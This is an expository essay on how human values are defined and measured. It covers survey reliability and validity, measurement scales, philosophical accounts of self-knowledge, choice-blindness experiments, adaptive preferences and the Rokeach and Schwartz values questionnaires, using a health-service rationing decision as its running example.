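# Can societies know what they value? How human values are measured, elicited and represented

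## What it means to know what people value

Measuring values means trying to find out, by methods others can check, what individuals and societies treat as important. Psychologists mostly use questionnaires, while economists study choices and ask what people would pay. Some public bodies bring citizens together to talk through a question. Governments use the results when deciding whether to build a dam or protect a wetland, and companies use them when designing products. The field has no settled vocabulary, and its practitioners disagree about whether some of what they measure exists before they ask about it.

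A health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between a drug that relieves severe pain without lengthening anyone's life and a cancer treatment that, for the same money, gives a smaller group of patients an extra year. Clinical trials can measure how far the pain falls and how long the cancer patients live, and accountants can work out what each treatment costs, but these figures don't settle how much relief is worth how much life. Somebody has to weigh one against the other, and there is a fair case that the weights should reflect what the people who use and fund the service care about. Britain takes its weights from surveys in which members of the public compare states of health. The official in charge therefore needs to know how much other people value pain relief and longer life, in a form that can be used in a calculation, and has to be able to defend that finding to the patients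 who lose out.

### Values, preferences, attitudes and interests

Suppose the official talks to a woman with chronic back pain. She believes that people should manage their own lives as far as they can, and she judges her own conduct, her children's choices and the government's policies by that standard. Independence is one of her values. A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge options. She would rather take the new drug than have an operation. That is a preference, a ranking of one option over another. She also thinks the health service is wrong to ration painkillers. That is an attitude, which *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* describes as an everyday judgement on a specific matter. She also has an interest in not becoming addicted. An interest here means whatever would in fact benefit her, and her doctor may know more about it than she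 does.

These differences matter when collecting data. Her neighbour may share her attitude to rationing because he values compassion and cares little for independence, but a poll on rationing would count them together without recording their reasons. Her preference for the drug may vanish when she reads about its side effects, while the value behind it stays the same. A value also doesn't determine what its holder will do. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, points out that two societies can both value achievement and differ enormously over what to achieve, how, and when. She also reviews experiments in which values influenced judgement only when something brought them to mind. People who valued loyalty and authority trusted their government more than others did when the subject was defence, where those values seemed relevant, but not when it was health care.

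What people value is also distinct from what is worth valuing. Steinert (2023), in *A Bridge Between Disciplines*, describes a division of labour in which philosophers mainly ask about the nature of value and goodness, and psychologists about what people find valuable. A survey can show that most citizens put independence above compassion, but not whether they are right to. Some claims about value can't be tested by any survey. The National Research Council's *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (2005), a report on how to bring the worth of nature into American policy, gives the example of an obscure fish population that, on one philosophical view, has value even if no human being thinks so. The official with the pain drug faces the same distinction. She can learn from a survey what the public values, but her decision to let those values count is a moral and political judgement that she has to make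 without it.

### Two definitions and what each leads people to measure

In 1951, the American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn gave the social sciences their most influential definition of a value. He defined it as a "conception" of "the desirable" that a person or group holds, openly or tacitly, and that influences their choice of means and ends. The important word is "desirable", which he distinguished from "desired". A man who likes spinach better than broccoli has a mere preference, but if he defends his choice by talking about vitamins, he is appealing to a value. Another man's value conflicts with his desire when he goes to church on Sunday morning although he would much rather play golf.

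Anyone who adopts this definition has to look for standards, which Kluckhohn said show in approval and blame, in the punishments a group hands out, in the effort people put into reaching or keeping something, and in regular patterns of choice that cost or convenience cannot explain. Many values stay unspoken, so the observer has to infer them, but Kluckhohn required that the observer be able to put each value into words that the person can understand and then accept or reject. To find out how strong a value is, a researcher can present values in pairs and ask which matters more, though Kluckhohn warned that the answers may not form a consistent ranking. For example, somebody may put loyalty above honesty, honesty above kindness, and kindness above loyalty.

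*A Primer on Nonmarket Valuation* (Champ, Boyle and Brown, 2017) gives the standard economic definition of value, which is based on exchange. The value of a change is the most of some other good that a person would give up to get it. The other good need not be money. A researcher can ask how much extra risk of dying on the road someone would accept in return for a lower risk of dying in a flood. But economists nearly always use money, and they call the largest sum a person would give up to obtain something that person's willingness to pay. This figure applies to a specific change, such as cleaner air in one city, and not to clean air as a principle. It also doesn't depend on the person's reasons, so the value someone places on spinach counts whether or not they want it for the vitamins.

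The economist sees that the churchgoer gave up a round of golf for a service and concludes that church was worth at least as much to him as the golf. Kluckhohn's follower wants to know whether he went gladly or out of duty, and what he thinks of people who stay away. For the pain drug, the economist reports how much money, or how many months of life, people would trade for a given amount of relief. Kluckhohn's follower reports the principles that people think a health service should follow, and perhaps some idea of which they would defend hardest. The official can put the economist's answer straight into her calculation, but she will need the other answer when she has to explain the decision.

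Each method also leaves something out by design. A price can measure what someone values only if that person would accept some trade. Champ and colleagues concede that this rules out somebody who holds to "freedom at all costs", and the National Research Council makes the same point about rights, since no sum can express a loss that nothing can make up for. A price also depends on what people can afford. Of two patients who want the drug equally badly, the richer will usually offer more. Kluckhohn's approach avoids both difficulties but gives no rate of exchange. Champ and colleagues call the evidence limited and mixed on whether different ways of measuring how much people value a thing agree with one another.

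In the plainest usage, a "value" is a general standard, a "preference" is a ranking of options, and willingness to pay is a preference expressed as a number. Kluckhohn recommended much the same distinction between values and preferences.

### Robin Williams and the uses of knowing

The idea that a society should deliberately collect such information is older than most of the methods now in use. Robin Williams, a Cornell University sociologist who had worked in the research branch of the United States War Department during the Second World War, wanted data on values to become part of "societal self-awareness and self-direction" (*Individual and Group Values*, 1967). Popular books of the time told Americans that they had become conformists, were obsessed with status, and no longer believed in anything strongly enough to die for it. Irritated by these claims, Williams kept asking what evidence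 supported them. He judged the existing data on values "scanty, fragmentary, and diffuse", partly because nobody had used the same measures twice.

His remedy was to survey people regularly using comparable questions. For example, American policy towards offenders had shifted somewhat from punishment towards treatment, and he thought periodic surveys of the relevant values would help officials evaluate the new policies. He thought practical methods for this already existed. He also expected better data to create new problems, but this did not worry him.

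A society that only wants to understand itself can tolerate a rough or disputed finding. Once the finding determines how money is spent, people who dislike it will look for its faults, and people who stand to gain will try to influence the next one. To guide decisions, information about values therefore has to meet four requirements, and it can fail any one of them while meeting the rest.

A measure of values has to be reliable, which means that repeating it gives the same result. Suppose interviewers ask a thousand people in March whether pain relief or longer life matters more, then ask them again in April, and four hundred change their answers although nothing relevant has happened. The totals may hardly change, since switches in one direction cancel those in the other, but the interviewers can no longer say what any of those four hundred people value.

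A measurement of what people value has to be credible, meaning that people who did not make it can check it and have reason to believe it. If a drug's manufacturer announces that 80 per cent of the public want the drug funded, and will not release the questions or say how it found its respondents, the figure might be right, but nobody outside the company has reason to believe it.

A measure of what people value has to be secure, meaning that it is hard for respondents, outsiders and the measuring body itself to distort. An open poll on a health service's website is not secure, because a patients' group can urge its members to vote and a company can pay strangers to vote repeatedly.

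Knowledge of what people value also has to be usable. A careful national survey might find that nine in ten people consider compassion very important in health care. The official can accept that finding and still not know whether to fund the pain drug or the cancer treatment, since both choices are compassionate.

### Validity when there is no true score

Credibility depends heavily on validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it claims to capture. If each person's score on a questionnaire is the sum of a steady part and a random error, reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from the steady part. When that share is 0.64, the scores correlate with the steady part at 0.8, the square root of 0.64 (a correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). They cannot correlate more closely than 0.8 with anything that the random error does not affect. Low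 reliability therefore limits validity, but high reliability does not guarantee it, because the steady part may be the wrong thing. For example, a respondent who likes to seem kind will rate compassion highly in March and again in April. Oyserman names this wish for the questioner's approval as one of the standing weaknesses of self-report. Another is that people may not be able to judge what they value when asked directly.

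No instrument shows how much independence truly matters to someone, so psychologists can't check a questionnaire about it the way a thermometer maker can check a thermometer against a better one. Instead, they test the questionnaire against a set of predictions, a procedure called construct validation. They first define the value and state what should follow if the questionnaire measures it. For example, friends should describe high scorers as independent, and high scorers should more often choose to do without help when the occasion arises. Scores should have little relation to scores on a test of the desire for approval, and groups expected in theory to differ should have different scores. The researchers then collect the data and see how many of the predictions hold.

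The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, for example, theorized that some values go together and others compete. If the theory and the questionnaire are both sound, people who rate honesty highly should tend to rate forgiveness and helpfulness highly too, and ratings of self-direction should lie far from ratings of conformity. Oyserman reports that Schwartz found roughly this pattern in data mostly from teachers and students in 20 countries, with China as the exception. The result is evidence against respondents having ticked boxes at random, but it is weaker evidence about how much any one of them cares about honesty.

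If a prediction fails in such a test, the questionnaire may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the value may not have come to mind when the person acted, as in the experiments on trust in government. If two questionnaires agree, the reason may be that flattering answers raise the scores on both. The most persuasive support comes from agreement between methods with different weaknesses, such as a questionnaire, a friend's description and a record of what the person did. This evidence of validity builds up for a given use and a given population, so an official may learn very little about pensioners in pain from a questionnaire that works well for comparing students.

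### What the numbers allow

Even if a questionnaire is valid, it matters what sort of numbers it yields. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether anyone could measure a human sensation, and ended in disagreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measuring means assigning numbers according to a rule, and that the useful question is which rule. His test was how far one can change the numbers without losing any of the information in them. A conclusion that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers gives no information about the world.

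A patient tries two drugs for three days each and rates her relief every evening from 1 to 4. She rates drug A 1, 2 and 4, and drug B 2, 2 and 2. The average is 2.33 for A and 2 for B, so A seems better.

If the ratings show only that a 4 is better than a 3, a 3 better than a 2 and a 2 better than a 1, they form an ordinal scale. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 1, 5, 6 and 7, would work equally well. With those numbers, drug A's evenings become 1, 5 and 7, which average 4.33, while drug B's average is 5, so B overtakes A even though the patient's answers haven't changed. Averages are therefore unsafe on an ordinal scale, but we can still say which rating is higher, count how often each occurs and find the middle one (a 2 for both drugs, or a 5 for both after the change).

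If equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of relief, it is an interval scale. The only harmless changes are multiplying every number by the same positive amount and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Doubling the original ratings and adding 10 turns A's evenings into 12, 14 and 18 and B's into 14 each, and A's average is still higher, at 14.67 to 14. The patient can therefore compare averages. The patient can also compare differences, since the step from 2 to 4 was twice the step from 1 to 2, and the step from 14 to 18 is still twice the step from 12 to 14. But the patient cannot say that one evening brought twice as much relief as another, because the ratings 2 and 4 have become 14 and 18, and 18 is not twice 14.

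To say "twice as much", she needs a ratio scale, on which zero means no relief at all. The only change she can then safely make is to multiply every rating by the same positive number. Changing her ratings to 10, 20 and 40 in this way keeps every ratio intact. Money counted in pounds is also a ratio scale, but a patient who offers £40 doesn't necessarily care twice as much as one who offers £20. No choice of scale removes the difficulty of comparing strength of feeling between people.

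Stevens observed that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal, yet psychologists average them anyway. He did not want to forbid this, since it often leads to fruitful results, but he advised caution in drawing conclusions. Some statisticians think his categories do harm when people treat them as strict rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson argue that people who apply the categories have never answered the classical criticisms and ignore later advances in data analysis. A sensible practice between the two positions is to renumber the answers in several plausible ways and check whether the conclusion still holds, which it does not in the example of the two drugs.

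Suppose the official is deciding between the cancer treatment, which would give 50 people an extra year of life, and the drug, which would give 1,000 people a year without pain. A survey that ranks the extra year above the pain-free year does not help her, because the ranking is the same whether people think the extra year is slightly better or fifty times better. If one person's gain counts the same as another's, the drug is the better buy as long as an extra year of life is worth fewer than 20 pain-free years. To learn whether the public values it above or below that threshold, she has to compare the sizes of the two improvements, which requires at least an interval scale.

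## How people know their own values

A woman with back pain can tell an interviewer that her back hurts because she feels it. It is harder for her to report how important independence is to her, because a value shows in how a person judges and acts over years, and nothing she feels while answering captures all of that. She still ticks "very important" within seconds, and everyone who later uses the survey assumes that she was in a position to know. Philosophers disagree about what puts her in that position, and in psychologists' experiments people have made surprising mistakes about themselves.

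### Looking at the thing in question

The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people rarely look inward to find out what they believe. Someone who wonders whether he believes a third world war is coming thinks about armies and governments, just as he would if he wondered whether one is coming. Once he has reached a conclusion about the war, he can also say what he believes. Philosophers call this transparency, because he sees through the question about his mind to a question about the world.

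Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), extended the idea to wanting. To find out whether she wants to go to the seaside on Saturday, the woman thinks about the sea air, the long drive and her back. If going seems desirable to her, she concludes that she wants to go. Byrne argues that people who follow this rule usually gain knowledge of what they want, because they usually do want what they judge desirable. The rule requires only the ability to judge whether the trip is desirable, not a special faculty for observing her own mind. The theory also explains why she knows her own wants better than her doctor does. He may judge the trip desirable too, but his judgement has no connection with what she wants.

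A respondent asked about independence can consider whether it is important that people manage their own lives, and think about her mother's last years in a care home. But people can judge something important without caring about it. A depressed man may judge that an evening with friends would be good and have no wish to go. Byrne accepts such exceptions, and thinks that someone who knows he is depressed can stop relying on the rule. A survey respondent may have no such reason to doubt her answer. She can sincerely judge that equality is important although it has never affected anything she felt or did, and she then reports what she thinks is worth valuing rather than what she values.

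### Working it out from the evidence

Krista Lawlor, in "Knowing What One Wants" (2009), describes a mother who wonders whether she wants another child. Reasons for and against don't settle the question. But she notices that she lingers over the baby clothes she is putting away, and that she keeps imagining a baby in the house and feels longing when she does. On Lawlor's account, she infers that the most likely cause of these experiences is that she wants another child. Her husband could make the same inference from her behavior, but he has less evidence because he can't observe what she imagines. She can also be wrong, and can test her conclusion by imagining that the question is settled and seeing whether she feels relief or disappointment.

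Quassim Cassam argues in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that people get most of the self-knowledge they care about by inference of this kind. Knowing what you value takes evidence, and people often get it wrong, whereas it is trivial to know that you believe you are wearing socks. He objects that the transparency method can replace an easy question with a hard one. A man who wants another drink usually knows it well before he has worked out whether he has good reason to want one. On Cassam's view, the woman with back pain should recall how she felt when a nurse dressed her and what she said when her daughter offered to move in.

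But her evidence may be selective, since she may remember the times she refused help and forget the times she asked for it. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the psychological research, puts motives for repressing or suppressing unwelcome thoughts first among the usual explanations of why people don't know themselves.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran thinks that somebody who knew her own values only from evidence would be in a strange position. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he imagines a patient whose analyst persuades her that she believes someone close to her has betrayed her. The evidence for this is good, but when she considers how that person behaved, she finds no betrayal. She knows about her belief as she might know about a stranger's, and it plays no part in her own thinking about what happened. Normally, Moran argues, people answer a question about their attitudes by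 making up their minds. Someone who says that independence matters to her commits herself to its importance and takes on responsibility for defending it. It would be odd for her to add that she has no idea whether it is important. Moran's account applies to attitudes that people hold for reasons, which usually include their values. It does not cover every desire, since people feel hungry whatever they think about food.

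Charles Taylor went further in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977). People choose between two cakes by asking which they would enjoy more, but they also judge their desires themselves as noble or base, brave or cowardly, which Taylor called strong evaluation. Their sense of what is noble or base often starts out confused, and putting it into words both clarifies and changes it. Suppose the woman has always called her refusal of help stubbornness, and a friend suggests that she is protecting her dignity. If that description seems right to her, she may stop feeling guilty and refuse help more firmly, and what she values will have changed slightly. Taylor thought some descriptions were more faithful than others, and that people could deceive themselves with flattering ones. But if he is right that describing values changes them, the woman partly creates the value she reports to the interviewer. Research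 on constructed preferences takes this possibility much further.

People can make up their minds about what they value without changing what they do. After a heart attack, a man can resolve to put his health above his work, sincerely tell an interviewer so, and still answer work emails from his hospital bed that evening. His answer expresses a real commitment, but it doesn't reliably predict what he will do.

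### Wanting to want

David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. Lewis reasoned that valuing is a favourable attitude, so it has to be a feeling, a belief or a desire, and he argued for desire. But a thoughtful addict can desire his drug without valuing it, because he hates desiring it. On Lewis's definition, a woman can value her independence even on a day when she doesn't want it. She may be exhausted and happy to let her daughter run the house, but wish that she still wanted to run it herself.

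Lewis then used this definition to propose that, roughly, something is a value for a group of people if they would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. This means picturing vividly and in detail what life would be like with it and without it. He allowed that people might respond differently, so something could be a value for some of them and not for others.

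This implies a method for finding out, in which a person imagines the thing as thoroughly as she can and then notices whether she wants to want it. The result is evidence but never proof, because she can't be sure that she has imagined enough, and other people may respond differently. The method also separates what she values now from what she would value after imagining both lives in full, which a questionnaire could easily confuse. She may be able to report the first, since it depends on her present desires about her desires, but the second is a prediction about a condition she has never been in.

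One objection to Lewis uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't value it. A defender of Lewis can reply that a desire should count only if the person wants to have it for its own sake, and the doctor wants the craving as a means. A survey designer would then have to ask people why they want to want things, and people are not always good at explaining their reasons.

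### Wrong about the reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in a shop of whether people know what influences their judgements. The researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when he suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. A similar study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found a preference for whichever was on the right. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement afterwards with whatever cause seems plausible, rather than by observing what led to it.

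A further experiment tested whether people rely on anything better than plausibility when they explain their own judgements. Participants read a file about a woman, judged her in four respects, and estimated how much particular facts, such as her good looks, had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The two groups' estimates correlated closely (0.77 to 0.99). For judgements of the woman's intelligence, participants' estimates correlated strongly with the real effects (0.94), but so did the outsiders' (0.98). For judgements of how much they liked her, participants' estimates correlated negatively with the real effects (-0.31).

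Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics who reanalysed the data from the file experiment argued that participants did have some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also granted that a person knows more than any observer about "his emotions, evaluations, and plans". A shopper who preferred the stockings on the right knew that she preferred them, even though she was wrong about why.

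The result is more troubling for values than for preferences, because researchers often infer values from the reasons people give, as Kluckhohn did with the man who defended his spinach by talking about vitamins. If people make up their reasons from what sounds plausible in their culture, his answer may be better evidence about his culture than about him.

### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people recognize their own moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Participants then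 read some of the statements aloud and discussed them, but the researchers had secretly reversed the meaning of two of them, for example by changing "forbidden" to "permitted", while leaving the ratings the same. The original statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page and exposed the new version underneath.

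Participants corrected about half of the reversed answers, usually saying that they must have misread the question, but 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters, who did not know which answers had been reversed, read transcripts of participants' explanations. They unanimously judged that 53 per cent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of what they had marked. Participants noticed reversals more often when their opinion on the question was strong, but they still missed 31.4 per cent of reversals when their original rating had been a 1 or a 9. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better than others at noticing reversals.

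Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight afterwards, so they could not test whether the new opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed the explanation for a week. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants marked their agreement with political proposals on a line from 0 to 100. Software moved two of their marks across the midpoint before they reviewed some of their answers with the experimenter. Participants again accepted about half of the changes. A week later, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original mark, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of the unaltered answers. Having to give reasons for the false answer increased the immediate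 shift by about 10 points.

These percentages may exaggerate the trick's effect, because participants decided which changes to accept and tended to accept those to answers they had felt less sure about. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the untouched ones. The researchers estimate that the trick had moved answers by an average of about 5 points after a week in the first experiment and 7 in the second. That effect is modest, but large for a few minutes' conversation in which nobody argued with the participants. Strandberg and colleagues note that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), which used faces instead of politics, found a shift in preferences at the time but none a week later.

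### Did they really not notice?

Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then handed them the other photograph. They did not object to 87 per cent of these swaps, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. But people may notice a swap and not mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes an experiment in which 41 people chose between photographs on a screen and then explained their choices, eight of which the computer had swapped. They objected to 56.4 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants could identify most of the others, which brought the total reported to 92.1 per cent. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention. Ten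 people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Some of the apparent blindness is therefore politeness or trust in the experimenter. But politeness probably doesn't explain the moral results. When Hall and colleagues questioned participants afterwards with increasingly strong hints, few claimed to have noticed more than they had mentioned. In a second experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which used faces, participants left about a quarter of the swaps unreported even after the explanation. People who were only being polite would also have had no reason to repeat the false answer on paper a week later.

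The experiments are also compatible with people having stable values. Participants corrected about half of the reversals, and the answers that weren't altered stayed the same on average. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party allegiance hardly changed in almost four decades. Most of the statements concerned particular policies, and the general principles mostly set one value against another. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety can give honest reasons for either allowing or forbidding surveillance. When she defends an answer she didn't give, she may be drawing on a value she has held all her life and changing only which of the two she puts first. None of these studies tried to convince religious people that they were atheists. But this is of limited help to the official with the pain drug, who needs to know precisely how people weigh one value against another.

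### Experiences that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even perfect knowledge of one's present values is not enough to settle some choices. Her main example is having a first child. Nobody can know what this is like without doing it, and it may change what the parent cares about most. In decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child cannot do this because she doesn't know what value to assign to being a mother. Asking parents won't help, since they judge with values that parenthood gave them. Paul compares them to vampires who tell their human friends that life as a vampire is wonderful.

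Richard Pettigrew replied that the woman can treat the missing value as one more uncertainty. Suppose she rates a childless life at 5, and evidence from women like her suggests a 70 per cent chance that she would rate motherhood at 10 and a 30 per cent chance that she would rate it at -4. Motherhood then scores 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, which is higher than 5, so she should have the child. Elizabeth Harman similarly argued that a person can learn from reliable testimony that something would be good for her without knowing what it is like. Paul answered that the woman can't learn from figures about other women which group she belongs to, and that if she decides by them she has stopped choosing her life from her own point of view.

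Pettigrew's calculation also uses the values of the mother she would become. If her present self rates that life at only 2, and she gives both selves equal weight, the average is 3.9 and she should stay childless. Pettigrew has proposed ways to weight past, present and future selves, but the woman's present desires alone do not determine the right weights. Surveys that ask healthy people how bad chronic pain would be have a similar problem, because respondents can only guess what it is like and may come to care about different things once they have it.

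### Wanting only what one can get

Values can also change without any dramatic experience, to fit what a person is able to have. In the fable, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable as a model for adaptive preferences, which adjust to a person's limited options without the person intending or noticing it. Elster distinguished them from the preferences of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. Adaptive preferences are a serious problem for any government that aims to give people what they want, because once people stop wanting something they can't have, keeping it from them no longer counts as a loss.

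Amartya Sen cited a survey made near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers surveyed described their health as poor or indifferent. Only about one in forty widows did, although widows in that society were badly deprived. Sen concluded that people with little hope of improvement learn not to complain. A planner who relied on the survey would have sent help to the widowers instead of the widows. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, a labourer in Kerala who carried bricks for decades on lower pay than the men and did not protest because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure a list of central capabilities for everyone, including bodily health and some control over one's surroundings, whatever people say they want. She does not object to every case in which people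 adjust their desires to what is possible, since a child who gives up the hope of flying like a bird loses nothing she was owed.

Critics call this paternalism, because the researcher decides whose wishes are genuine, and the people whose wishes she discounts are usually poor, female or disabled. Uma Narayan pointed to women in Delhi who complained about the veil but chose to keep wearing it because they knew exactly what they would lose by taking it off. Harriet Baber made a similar point about Jayamma, who may have wanted higher pay all along but seen no use in asking. In that case, her bad options limited her choices without changing her desires. Elizabeth Barnes objected that the same reasoning allows others to dismiss disabled people who say that their lives are good. Serene Khader defends a middle position, on which suspecting that someone's wishes are adaptive is a reason to talk to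 her but does not justify overruling her.

The critics have the stronger case on the factual question of what people value. A woman who came to value independence because nobody ever helped her does value it, and a survey that records this is correct. How she came to value it matters only for how much weight the official should give it. But when people still want something they have given up hope of getting, their silence about it is misleading, and better questions can correct the mistake.

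### What a survey designer should do

A survey designer who accepts Byrne's account should describe what she is asking about as concretely as possible, because respondents will answer by thinking about it. "Should patients choose their own treatment when their doctor disagrees?" gives them something more specific to think about than "How important is autonomy to you?" But people can find something important without caring about it, so she also needs to ask what part it plays in their lives.

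If Lawlor and Cassam are right, respondents need time and evidence. An interviewer can ask what they did the last time someone offered them help and how they felt about it, then interview them again after they have kept a diary for two weeks. The interviewer can also ask one of their friends, who has less evidence but may have fewer reasons to overlook some of it.

If people make up their minds while answering, as Moran and Taylor give reason to think, a survey may change the population it measures. The designer can check this by interviewing a random half of her sample in March and everyone in April. If the two halves differ in April by more than chance would explain, the March interview had an effect. She should also let people describe what matters to them in their own words before she offers hers. Someone who follows Lewis would also ask, "Do you wish you cared about this more, or less,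 than you do?", but only after respondents had pictured life with and without the thing in question.

The experiments on choice blindness suggest reading answers back accurately, making them easy to correct, and asking respondents how sure they are. They also suggest collecting all the ratings before asking for any explanations, since explaining a wrong answer can strengthen it. Hall and colleagues propose reversing people's answers to test which changes matter enough to them to notice. Researchers can explain the trick afterwards, but a dishonest pollster could use it to shift opinions. People outside the polling organization therefore need to be able to check that it recorded and repeated the answers accurately.

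Paul's argument is a reason to record whether respondents have lived through what they are judging, and to publish the two groups' answers separately. An interviewer can look for adaptation by changing the options. For example, he might ask a patient which treatment she wants, then which she would want if both were free and available at her local hospital. If her answer changes, the designer should report both answers and let the official choose between them.

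## Values questionnaires

Diaries, friends' reports and repeat interviews are too expensive for most surveys, so most of what researchers know about the values of whole populations comes from questionnaires that people finish in a few minutes. Someone has to decide in advance which values to include, because respondents can only answer about those.

### From a list of 36 to a circle of ten

In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the American psychologist Milton Rokeach listed 18 goals in life, such as freedom, salvation and a world at peace, and 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty, ambition and obedience. He asked people to rank each set by importance as guiding principles. Ranking 18 values puts all 153 possible pairs in order, so nobody could call everything very important. But a ranking doesn't show how much more important one value is than another. A man who puts freedom just ahead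 of family security can produce the same ranking as a man who would give up all his family's security to be free.

Rokeach chose his 36 values from several hundred candidates, and critics thought his grounds for choosing them were weak. Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker added that people who rank the same word may understand it differently. One respondent may take "freedom" to mean free elections, while another thinks of not having a boss.

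Rokeach had wanted a list of values that was "reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable". Shalom Schwartz (1994) started from that aim and used a theory to work out which values people everywhere should have. As Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, people have bodies to look after, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. Schwartz derived ten values from these requirements, because everyone needs goals for coping with them.

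He arranged the ten values in a circle. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and excitement) lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, which favour order and established ways. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people one knows) lie opposite power and achievement, which serve a person's own success. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, comes between stimulation and achievement.

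The order of values around the circle depends on which goals a person can pursue in a single action. A clerk who defies her manager acts on self-direction and probably gets some stimulation from it, but she can't also be conforming. If people face such choices all their lives, those who care most about self-direction should usually care more about stimulation too, and less about conformity. Ratings of neighbouring values should therefore correlate strongly. The correlations should weaken as values get farther apart, and be zero or negative for values on opposite sides of the circle.

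Schwartz compared the circle to the spectrum of colours, which people can divide into as many named colours as they find useful. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19 values. They split security, for example, into personal safety and the stability of society, because a study in Italy, Spain and Germany had found that people who cared about a stable society were much more likely to think that immigration did harm, while concern for personal safety made no difference.

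### Testing the circle

Researchers test the theory by having a computer map the questionnaire's items as points. The computer places two points close together if people who rate one item highly also tend to rate the other highly. The researchers then check whether they can draw a border around each value's items, and whether the resulting regions follow the predicted order.

In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) mapped 19 values using responses from 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. At least 17 of the values had their own region on the map in 80 per cent of the samples. The map divided cleanly into four broad groups, arranged opposite each other around a circle, in all 15. The finer order matched the theory less closely, since benevolence and universalism were swapped in every sample.

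Some of the researchers' choices made the results more likely to fit the theory. They dropped nine of their 57 items after a first look at the data, and they counted a region as distinct even if it contained one stray item. They also started the computer analysis from the predicted arrangement, although they report that a standard starting point produced very similar maps. About two thirds of the participants were students, who may have thought about such words more than most people.

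Large random samples support the broad pattern too. GESIS, a German social science institute, analysed the 2012 European Social Survey. Among Germans, benevolence correlated at 0.83 with its neighbour universalism, and tradition at -0.36 with stimulation. But achievement and power correlated at 0.98 once the analysts had allowed for random error, so the questionnaire barely distinguished them. The theory's account of which values go together and which compete is well supported, but the evidence for the exact number of values is weaker.

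### From portraits to scores

Schwartz's original questionnaire, like Rokeach's, presented abstract words such as "equality" and "wealth". To answer it, people must already have put their values into words. For his Portrait Values Questionnaire, Schwartz instead wrote short descriptions of people, called portraits, and respondents say how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey used a version with 21 portraits, which most people complete in two to five minutes.

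The woman with back pain would read, for example, "It is important to her to make her own decisions about what she does." A second sentence adds that this person likes to be free and not to depend on others. The respondent chooses one of six answers: "very much like me", "like me", "somewhat like me", "a little like me", "not like me" and "not like me at all". Four of the six express some likeness because people in Schwartz's trials used that side of the scale more often, and he wanted finer distinctions there.

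The analyst scores each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), then averages the items for each value. Universalism has three items, and each of the other values has two. Suppose the woman gives a 6 to the self-direction portrait about making one's own decisions and a 4 to the one about liking to think up new ideas and be creative. Her self-direction score is 5.0, which is a poor measure of her independence because half of it comes from a question about creativity.

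The last step, called centring, is to subtract the person's average across all 21 answers from their score on each value. One respondent averages 4.5 and scores 5.0 on benevolence, so his centred score is +0.5. Another averages 3.0 and scores 4.0, so her centred score is +1.0, which is higher than his even though her original score was lower.

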